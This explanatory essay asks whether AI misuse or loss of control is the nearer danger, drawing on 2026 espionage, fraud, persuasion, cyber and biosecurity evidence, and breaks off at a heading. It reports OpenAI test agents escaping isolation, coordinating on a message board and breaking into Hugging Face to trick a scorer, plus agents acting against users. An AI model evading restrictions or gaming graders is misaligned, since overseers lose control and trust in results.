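# Is misuse of AI or change too fast to understand the nearer danger?

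## What is being compared, and what "nearer" means

Artificial intelligence could do great harm in two broad ways. People could use AI systems to attack, defraud or dominate other people, or the systems could improve so fast that nobody, including their developers, could understand what they do and correct it. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about which danger is nearer, partly because they mean different things by "nearer danger". Two people who agree on every fact can still give opposite answers if one is thinking of harm that has already happened and the other of harm that nobody could undo.

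### One case of each

Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic shut down a spying operation that ran partly on its own Claude models. Anthropic judged the targets and methods consistent with Russian state espionage. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more than 20 target organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and makers of drone parts. The spies took more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African government agency. AI did much of the work, including running the phishing emails, sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, and rebuilding the spies' software whenever a security product detected it. People picked the targets and stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions. Anthropic chose the case as one of the most notable it had found, so it is good evidence of how far misuse can go but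 not of how common such operations are.

The other case began as a test of how well several models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, could hack. In July 2026 OpenAI ran the models as AI agents, systems that work through long tasks on their own, and meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. The agents got round both barriers. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, went through the records. According to Redwood Research's *Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not find out for about a week.

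The two investigators told Forlini that the agents could already produce the test's answers before the attack. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the scorer OpenAI was using did not make the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the break-in gained them nothing. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and writes of "dangerous actions that no human directed". It had lowered the models' usual safeguards for the test, so the incident is weak evidence about the products it sells.

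Both cases are computer break-ins, and a victim might not have been able to tell them apart. They differ in whether a person wanted the break-in to happen.

### Where each danger begins and ends

**Misuse** means that a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to harm others or take power from them. *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?*, an introductory page on AI safety, illustrates this with fire. Setting a village alight on purpose is misuse, but a cooking fire that spreads and burns down a city is not.

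Negligence is harder to classify. A company that releases a system it has good reason to think unsafe intends no harm, but "accident" seems too lenient a word. In an online discussion titled *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter takes the original post to mean that a large part of the risk of human extinction may come from cases that fit neither category. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. That seems right, so negligence falls outside misuse because nobody intends the harm, and how much blame the company deserves is a separate question.

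How much a chatbot's role in a crime matters depends on uplift, which is how much an AI system raises someone's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools they had before. Anthropic looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. A fraudster who asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in a letter has misused it, but with almost no uplift.

**Loss of control** means that AI systems act against what the people responsible for them want, in ways those people cannot stop or reverse. Some published definitions are stricter than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines it as systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for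 Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) requires only that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes three degrees. "Deviation" is minor and easy to interrupt, "bounded" loss of control is severe but still possible to interrupt, and "strict" loss of control is severe, permanent and worldwide.

The July incident meets the low bar but not the high one. OpenAI did not foresee what its agents would do and did not steer them for days, but once its staff noticed, they stopped the runs and locked the main model away. On the Playbook's scale, the incident ranks as deviation, or at most at the bottom of the bounded range. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on evidence from before December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control as they define it. The incident does not overturn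 that judgement, but it does show agents evading restrictions outside a staged experiment.

Bengio and colleagues also distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the people overseeing them, from passive loss, in which people hand over so many decisions that their control gradually weakens. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how passive loss could become complete even if every system does what its user wants. Each firm or government relies on AI a little more because its rivals do, until human feedback no longer shapes how society runs.

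**Loss of understanding** is a condition in which people can no longer explain, check or keep up with what AI systems do, whether or not anything has yet gone wrong. Any harm comes later, and may never come. The weeks before the July attack show how the condition can arise inside one company when nobody puts together the facts it already has. According to OpenAI, one internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp what the agents had been doing. They had the affected service rebuilt, which happened to wipe the board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new board.

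Developers have relied on people to spot bad behaviour in a model and penalise it during training. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that this safeguard breaks down once a more capable model's bad behaviour is too subtle or too complex for a person to recognise. Still, loss of understanding and loss of control can each happen without the other. An AI system might do exactly what its developers want while nobody is able to confirm it, and engineers can understand a self-copying computer worm perfectly and still fail to stop it. "Change too fast to understand" is therefore a claim that fast progress leads to loss of understanding, which in turn leads to loss of control, and either step could fail to hold.

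**Power concentration** means that a few people gain control over force, wealth or government that others can no longer check. It need not involve a crime or a malfunction. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) explains why better engineering does not remove it. If developers solve misalignment, the problem of AI systems pursuing aims that differ from those people meant them to have, the systems will do whatever their owners ask. If the systems are capable enough, their owners will hold more power than anyone has held before. The paper counts the resulting catastrophes as misuse, a label that is fair when the owners set out to dominate but fits badly when a company simply outgrows every institution that could restrain it.

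### How the main classifications divide the ground

Before 2019, most writers sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both labels describe only the last step in a chain of causes. They added a third perspective, structure, meaning the incentives and pressures around a technology. In one of their examples, a self-driving Uber car killed someone in 2018. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared a jumpy car would look bad beside competitors' cars and were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. In another example, Europe's railways in 1914 worked as designed and nobody misused them, but their interlocking timetables required fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and may have helped bring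 on the First World War.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses four categories, each with its own type of cause: malicious use (intentional), AI race (structural), organisational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal to the systems). Bengio and colleagues went back to three in 2026, with malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which follow from wide use of AI across society and include lost jobs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has three similar categories, with misalignment as the second. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists at least nine schemes. One of them sorts risks by who is accountable and has a type called "willful indifference", where negligence would fit.

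| Classification | Misuse | Loss of control | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accident | Structure (monopolies) |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use | Rogue AIs, or AI race if people cede control | Malicious use |
| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Misuse | Misalignment | Systemic risks |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use | Malfunctions | No section of its own |

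The first two dangers keep roughly the same place from row to row. Power concentration moves each time because it can start from a plot, market forces or both at once. In the 2026 report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, mentions concentration of power in a foreword, but none of the risk chapters is about it. A government that builds an AI system to identify dissidents is misusing AI today and may also be making itself impossible to remove, and a scheme that assigns each event to a single category cannot record both. Power concentration is best treated as a form of misuse when someone seeks it, but it also depends on one group pulling ahead faster than others can respond.

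Neither loss of understanding nor speed has a box in any row. Both are causes that affect every category. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would count the July incident as an accident, while Hendrycks and colleagues could put it under rogue AIs or, because warnings were missed, under organisational risks.

### From Good to the present

The mathematician I. J. Good described early on how machines might carry change beyond human comprehension. Good (1962) suggested building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, teaching it its own construction, and asking it to design a larger and cheaper one. The result would be "an explosive development in science". Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected people to understand the first such machine in part, because it would probably resemble a brain. In Good's account, people would lose that understanding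 with the second generation, which machines would design: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Good was hopeful about such a machine. He thought human survival depended on building one early, and that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also thought it was more likely than not to be built in the twentieth century, but it wasn't.

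The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge described the same mechanism without the hope. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted a runaway "beyond any hope of control", after which existing models of the world would be useless. He borrowed the word "singularity" from a remark by John von Neumann, and reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, but allowed that it might never come, for instance if the brain's computing power turned out to be far greater than most experts thought.

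Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly superhuman" mind is like a human one but much faster, while a "strongly superhuman" mind is better in kind, as a person's mind is better than a dog's however fast the dog thinks. He argued that speed alone was enough to defeat physical confinement, because a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards has years to talk its way out. The distinction still matters for oversight because people can record what a merely fast system does and study it later, or slow the system down, but neither helps if they couldn't follow its reasoning at any speed.

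The idea is now usually called recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces more capable AI systems. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) describes the fear as a cycle of rapid advance that escapes human control, and the analysts it interviewed were split. Peter Slattery of MIT gave the scenario credence but stressed uncertainty about whether the feedback loop is feasible. Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University thought the scenario received more media attention than its likelihood justified. The claim has also narrowed since 1993, when Vinge wrote about a future that nobody could foresee. Developers now worry about systems they are already running, and OpenAI's response to the July incident calls for safeguards that work at the agents' speed.

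### How much harm counts

Comparing dangers requires a common scale, and three levels are enough.

**Everyday harm** covers fraud, stolen data, harassment and other damage that existing institutions can absorb, however badly it hurts the victims. Both 2026 cases fall in this category.

**Mass harm** means thousands of deaths or many billions of dollars in damage from one event or a connected series. One of the best-known terrorist attacks with a chemical weapon, the cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 release of nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, falls well short of this threshold in deaths. Hendrycks and colleagues put the toll at 13 dead and 5,800 seriously injured. *Against racing to AGI* sets a far higher bar, reserving "catastrophic" for at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. A threshold in the thousands is useful because history contains enough such events to reason from.

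**Permanent loss of human control over the future** corresponds to the Playbook's strict loss of control, and it could begin without any deaths. An irreversible worldwide dictatorship also belongs at this level because, although a few humans would still be in charge, everyone else would have permanently lost their say. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise count both extinction and a permanent dystopia as catastrophes from which humanity could not recover.

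### Four meanings of "nearer"

"Nearer" can mean already doing harm. In that sense misuse is clearly nearer, since criminals and spies are using AI against real victims now. There are also signs of the danger from change too fast to understand. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR's review of agents inside four large AI companies, published in May 2026, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Most of the harm in those incidents was potential.

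"Nearer" can mean more likely to cause the first catastrophe, meaning the first event to reach mass harm. Present harm is a poor guide to this. Thousands of small frauds do not amount to a pandemic, and a danger that has had no victims so far may need only one new capability to have many. The first danger to cause a catastrophe is also not necessarily the only one. *Against racing to AGI* points out that people could prevent catastrophic misuse for years and still suffer it later, when the technology or the people who hold it change.

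In a third sense, the nearer danger is the one that will become irreversible first, which can happen long before it does any damage. For example, once a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters, and nobody can recall it, even if the first serious abuse is years away.

The last meaning of "nearer" is "most urgent to act on", which depends on both when the harm is due and how long a remedy takes to prepare. Bengio and colleagues call the difficulty of deciding when to act an "evidence dilemma", because governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for proof.

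An invented timeline shows how different meanings of "nearer" can give different answers. Suppose that AI-assisted fraud continues as now, and that in 2029 a group uses AI in an attack that kills 5,000 people, but the country recovers. Suppose also that in 2027 AI companies hand most of their research to systems whose work the staff cannot check. By 2028 the successors of those systems run so much that nobody can remove them, though they kill no one until 2032. Defences against the attack take one year to build, and methods for checking the research take two.

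| Meaning of "nearer" | Misuse | Loss of control | Which is nearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already doing harm | Now | Not yet | Misuse |
| First catastrophe | 2029 | 2032 | Misuse |
| Soonest irreversible | Never | 2028 | Loss of control |
| Most urgent (latest safe start) | 2028 | 2026 | Loss of control |

The last row is the date of the event to prevent minus the time the remedy takes: 2029 minus one year, and 2028 minus two. If the defences against the attack took four years instead of one, work on them would have had to start in 2025, and misuse would become the more urgent danger even though the dates of harm stayed the same. Experts disagree about the real dates, but even with perfect forecasts of when each harm will strike, we couldn't fill in the last row without also knowing how long the remedies take.

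## How AI adds to hacking, fraud and manipulation

Most crimes that involve AI were already common before chatbots existed. The nearness of the danger from misuse depends on how much AI adds to them. Following a harm from the person who intends it to the victim helps show how much that is.

### From intent to harm

Someone willing to do harm first needs access to a capable model, and can open an account, steal one, or download an open-weight model. A commercial model may refuse the request, and its developer may notice the activity and close the account. If the person gets past these safeguards, the model speeds up part of the work, such as writing messages in a foreign language or sorting stolen files. The target's defences may still stop the attack. If they fail, the damage depends on what the attacker has reached.

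A simple formula turns the chain into a quantity:

**Expected harm = willing people × share able × attempts × success rate × damage**

"Share able" is the fraction of willing people who have the skill and tools to try. "Attempts" is how many times a year each of those people tries, and "damage" is the average loss from one successful attempt. A developer's safeguards lower the share able, and a target's defences lower the success rate.

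Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people are willing to steal companies' data and demand payment for it. Without AI, 2% of them know how, and those 2,000 people each make five attempts a year. Of the 10,000 attempts, 4% succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected harm is $80 million a year. AI then changes the factors as follows.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Change |
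|---|---|---|---|
| Willing people | 100,000 | 100,000 | none |
| Share able | 2% | 10% | × 5 |
| Attempts per able person | 5 | 15 | × 3 |
| Success rate | 4% | 5% | × 1.25 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $160,000 | × 0.8 |
| Expected harm per year | $80 million | $1.2 billion | × 15 |

The share of willing people who are able to carry out an attack rises most, because nearly all of them lacked the skill before. Average damage falls because small targets become worth attacking when attacks take less effort. But a spy agency's hackers are all skilled already, so AI can only help them try more often, succeed more often or do more damage each time.

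If safeguards kept out every newcomer in this example, the share of people able to attack would return to 2%, but the harm would still be $240 million because the skilled attackers now try three times as often. To get back to $80 million through better defences alone, the targets would have to cut the attackers' success rate from one in 20 to one in 300.

Multiplying averages gives the wrong total if the most skilled attackers also choose the richest targets. The formula also gives the same answer for a thousand thefts of $1 million as for one theft of $1 billion, even though the difference between them matters a great deal for mass harm.

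### What attackers have gained so far

The best public evidence on these factors comes from the companies whose models attackers use. In its September 2026 review of misuse, Anthropic argues that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools that used to separate state-backed groups from lone operators. It describes a lone French-speaking hacktivist (a hacker with political motives) who targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. The hacktivist then built a search engine over tens of millions of rows of leaked and stolen data that let anyone look up people linked to a political movement by name. The month-long campaign used AI access stolen from paying customers.

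Other attackers became faster. Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another break-in, they took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records.

None of these operations depended on a technique new to defenders, and attackers got in through familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and out-of-date software. Anthropic also warns that autonomy and harm are "separate axes", since people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. In its view, AI cuts the cost of an attack but leaves the potential payoff largely unchanged. That fits the worked example, in which AI mostly changes the share of people able to carry out an attack and the number of attempts.

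An earlier Anthropic study examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It similarly concluded that the most dangerous attackers now stand out for how well they organise the AI's work rather than for their technical skill. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary of the study by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3% of the accounts used AI to write malware. Because the study covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, it can't show what fraction of all criminals use AI, or how many of the banned users could have managed without it.

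Safeguards appear to slow attackers down and push some of them towards weaker models, but they don't keep a determined group out. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian spyware developer, but refused less consistently when the purpose of each request was harder to see. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never gained access to it. Another operator, whom Anthropic banned in May 2026, was back within days.

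### Harm AI caused, and harm where AI was present

A criminal who uses AI may do no more damage than they would have done without it. The harm AI caused is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if AI had not been available. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so anyone estimating the harm has to judge each case.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a scam network, very likely based in Cambodia, whose members used ChatGPT to invent romantic partners and investment experts, translate messages to their targets, and forge documents. They also used it to track workers' debts and disciplinary fines. Some of these workers may have been trafficked. The network may have contacted hundreds of people, and OpenAI does not know how much they lost. Before AI, scam compounds in the region did all of this with human translators and ordinary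 image editors. AI probably made the network cheaper to run, but little in the case suggests that the fraud depended on it.

A network of more than 20 dating apps, which Anthropic traced to a studio in China, is a better candidate for harm that AI caused. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people who thought they were talking to humans. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in that time. Matching that output would take about 350 people, each sending one message a minute for eight hours every day. The studio hired some real people, mainly for the video calls and social media contacts that made the apps look genuine. Anthropic documents the scale of the deception but gives no figure for the money lost, so the extent of the damage is unclear even in this case.

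For 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) made its first count of complaints that mention AI. PPC Land, a marketing news site, gives the totals as 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. IC3 received just over a million complaints in all, and total losses rose 26% from the year before to $20.877 billion. Complaints that mention AI therefore made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of losses.

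The FBI thinks the AI figures may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That is plausible, because the figures include only cases in which somebody noticed AI, and victims often can't tell whether a machine wrote a message. But the $893 million could also be too high as a measure of what AI caused, since it includes frauds that would have worked without AI.

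Investment scams are the costliest type of crime in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). Losses from them rose from $4.57 billion in 2023 to $6.57 billion in 2024 and $8.65 billion in 2025. iTnews reports that $632 million of the 2025 figure involved AI. Even if AI caused all of those losses, they would explain less than a third of the $2.08 billion rise from 2024 to 2025. Either AI is a minor cause of the growth in investment fraud or victims don't notice most of its use, and the complaints don't provide enough information to tell which.

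Trends in other types of crime were mixed. Complaints about phishing, in which criminals send fake messages to obtain passwords or money, fell from about 299,000 in 2023 to 192,000 in 2025, even though chatbots can easily write such messages. Complaints may have fallen because better fakes go unnoticed. Losses to people impersonating government officials almost doubled between 2024 and 2025, from $406 million to $798 million, and losses to romance and confidence scams rose by 38%. Both depend on long, convincing conversations, so we would expect losses to rise if AI were helping, but the FBI data don't show whether AI or something else caused the increase.

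### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.34 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, about seven times the total AI-linked losses that Americans reported to the FBI for 2025. Sinkewicz (2026) reported the next day, in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, that North Korean hackers were the suspects. The article quoted a commentator, Eric Schiffer, who saw the theft as the start of a wave of AI hacking.

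Binance published its own account a few days later. The hackers had spent months working their way in, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026). *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) lists a fake job interview, a tampered tool for software developers, and an AI tool that Binance used internally. Binance has since rebuilt systems and cancelled the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026). Binance also said it had replenished 98% of the affected assets, which protects customers but does not mean it recovered the stolen money.

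In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a cybersecurity expert says the company's own AI tools became part of the hack and exposed failures in workplace AI security. The headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, also attributes the hack to a failure inside the company, by employees who were "vibe coding", or having AI write software from loose instructions.

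The emphasis on Binance's own tools seems right. Fake recruiters and tampered software are old tricks, and a well-funded group with months to spare did not need a chatbot to use them. Still, turning a company's AI tool against it is a deliberate use of AI to do harm, so the theft counts as misuse. It also shows that AI can raise the success rate in the formula without making attackers more skilled, because each AI tool with access to valuable systems is another target for them. How much of the $6.34 billion loss was due to AI depends on whether the hackers would have found another route to the money. They might well have, since they had already deceived people inside the company.

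### Why Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview

The criminals in Anthropic's hacking cases used its ordinary models. On 7 April 2026 the company announced a much stronger one, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not offer it to the public because it feared what attackers could do with it. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in important software first. In the formula, the restriction keeps down the share of people able to attack, and the repairs lower the success rate.

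Some critics suspected that the danger was partly marketing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It distinguished two skills that an attacker needs: finding a flaw in software and exploiting it, which means working out how to use the flaw to make the software do something forbidden.

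Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of how well AI models exploit flaws into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people who had called the two models equal were looking at results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or at tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

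The gain in finding flaws is harder to measure. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked data-transfer software that its maintainers had already scanned with several AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious, which saves people time.

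A model that does well on tests may still be unable to break into a well-run organisation. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In one simulated network, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten tries, and no other model had completed it. The journalist Tom Quinn reports that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The effect of this improvement on actual crime is unknown, partly because the restriction on the model prevented criminals from trying it.

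Anthropic says it found no malicious hacking on Mythos or on Fable, a related model that it offers to the public with strong safeguards. That is mildly reassuring, although a company can only report the misuse it detects. It also means that holding back the strongest model does little to stop current hacking, since attackers can already do so much with weaker ones. The restriction matters for future attacks, and how long it helps depends on whether defenders fix software faster than rival developers build equally capable models.

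### How well AI persuades

Fraud and propaganda depend on changing what people believe, and AI has made it very cheap to produce the text they use. One French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Anthropic found that, despite this volume, most of them drew little visible interest from real readers. Of the nine influence operations it describes, those with the widest genuine reach spread their material through state media, including radio and television.

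Two experiments from 2026 help explain this, although their results seem to conflict. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four studies with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first study, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

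The advantage came from volume. AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over debaters with extra coaching. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and false claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as true ones.

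In the last of the four studies, people received a £1 bonus, and either an AI system or one of 18 professional canvassers asked them in a conversation to give some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the opinion studies again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

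In all these conversations, the participants had agreed to talk about the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose assistant and gave American voters four weeks to get used to it. Then they randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the assistant quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The second group used an ordinary assistant. The third did too, but had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

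Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical referendum on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would shift the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The smaller shift may be zero, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

Part of the explanation is that 40% of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the topic, even though the researchers had chosen one that offered many chances to bring it up and gave the assistant economic news partway through to create more. But people who did receive a hidden argument shifted their views by only about 0.07 standard deviations, so a passing remark is also much weaker than a real conversation. Velez and colleagues also found that users in the hidden-persuasion group rated the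 assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

The experiments are consistent if one separates how often AI tries to persuade people from how often it succeeds. AI often succeeds once someone is having the right conversation with it, but a company that wants to sway its users secretly has few chances to start one. Even so, a one-point shift could decide a close election, and a company could push harder than the researchers did if it accepted a greater risk of being caught.

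Fraudsters don't have the same difficulty, because they start the conversation and choose its subject, and a target who believes in the romance or the investment wants to keep talking. The evidence therefore gives more reason to worry about fraud than about secret political persuasion by chatbots. It is uncertain how far the donation result applies to fraud, since people give up a £1 bonus more easily than their savings.

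### How far "already here" goes

People already misuse AI to cause everyday harm. Some operations, such as the dating-app network, would have been very hard to run at the same scale without AI.

There is much less evidence of mass harm, defined here as thousands of deaths or many billions of dollars in losses. People reported losing $20.9 billion in 2025, but that total comes from a million mostly separate complaints. None of the hacking or fraud cases described here is known to have killed anyone. The Binance theft comes closest to the threshold and arguably reached it on money alone, but there is no clear sign that AI made the difference. Biological weapons could reach the threshold in a quite different way and need separate evidence.

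Everyday attacks could still lead to mass harm if there are enough of them. Suppose one in 100,000 successful break-ins spreads out of control and does mass harm. In the worked example, attackers without AI succeed 400 times a year, so this would happen about once in 250 years. With AI they succeed 7,500 times a year, so it would happen about once in 13 years, even though no single attack has become more powerful.

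The estimate assumes that a newcomer's break-in is as likely to spread as an expert's. Newcomers tend to hit smaller targets, which would make the true interval longer. But a small company can be a way into many others. In Anthropic's records, one ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

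## How AI could help someone cause mass casualties

A single biological attack could do more harm than all everyday frauds and break-ins combined. Even a very unlikely attack adds heavily to expected harm if it could kill a million people. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, estimates how much AI could raise this risk. Suppose AI enabled an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to produce a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1%, or from about once in 670 years to once in 100.

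GovAI equates that rise with 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. The dollar figure is nearly five times what people reported losing to internet crime in 2025. The death figure implies an average of roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. In most years no such deaths would occur, so nobody could check the estimate by waiting to see what happens.

Two barriers have kept mass-casualty attacks rare. Very few people want to kill strangers in huge numbers, and most of them lack the skill. AI probably has little effect on the first barrier but may weaken the second. If 1% of the people who want to carry out such an attack could do so today, and AI raised that share to 11%, there would be eleven times as many capable attackers. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts. Seventy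 per cent thought that AI already makes the development of a biological weapon meaningfully more likely, or will within two to three years. They saw the lower barrier for less skilled people and states as AI's main threat.

### The stages of an attack

An attacker has to get through several stages, and AI advice helps much more at some than at others.

| Stage | What AI advice can add | What still stops people |
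|---|---|---|
| Planning | Research summaries, comparison of options, logistics | Refusals, and errors the user fails to notice |
| Getting materials | Help in working out what is needed | Sellers' checks on customers and orders |
| Laboratory work | Instructions and troubleshooting | Lack of practice, failed experiments, wrong advice |
| Production and release | Estimates and general planning | Scale, equipment and physical difficulty |
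| Avoiding detection | Some help with secrecy | Police work, disease monitoring, medical response |

Failure at any stage ends the attempt. If an attacker's plans were already good enough half the time, perfect advice on planning could at most double the overall chance of success. The later barriers therefore still matter, and governments could strengthen them without regulating AI. The Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard, proposes a centralised US system for screening DNA orders, licences for sensitive laboratory equipment, and better monitoring of wastewater for signs of an outbreak.

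Chemical weapons are a smaller worry than biological ones because a poison harms only the people it reaches, while a contagious disease can spread far beyond where it starts. The experts in the survey were more concerned about pandemics than about chemical attacks. Even Aum Shinrikyo, with money and trained scientists, fell far short of mass harm in Tokyo. According to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an AI system built to discover drugs can generate 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours when run in reverse. But attackers already had enough known poisons to choose from, and they would still have to make and deliver any new ones.

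### Tests against expert virologists

AI models now do better than most virologists on written tests of practical virology. The usual measure is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about problems that come up in laboratory work. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialities, according to METR (2026).

Later models have extended their lead over experts. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%, compared with 48% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and 22% for experts, according to *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview. Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, scored 58% on an updated version of the test, according to its system card, the safety document Anthropic publishes with each model. The score has barely changed since Mythos Preview, either because the remaining questions are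 very hard or because the models are no longer improving much at this kind of task.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places its own model among the best on the text-only questions, but cautions that the test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. A high score therefore does not mean that a model could guide someone through an attack.

AI does help some of this knowledge reach people who lack it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks done entirely at a computer. Ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy, and 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field. That is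 a large gain, but a novice can sometimes get a written question right by copying the model's answer, whereas laboratory work requires carrying out the steps by hand.

### The laboratory trial

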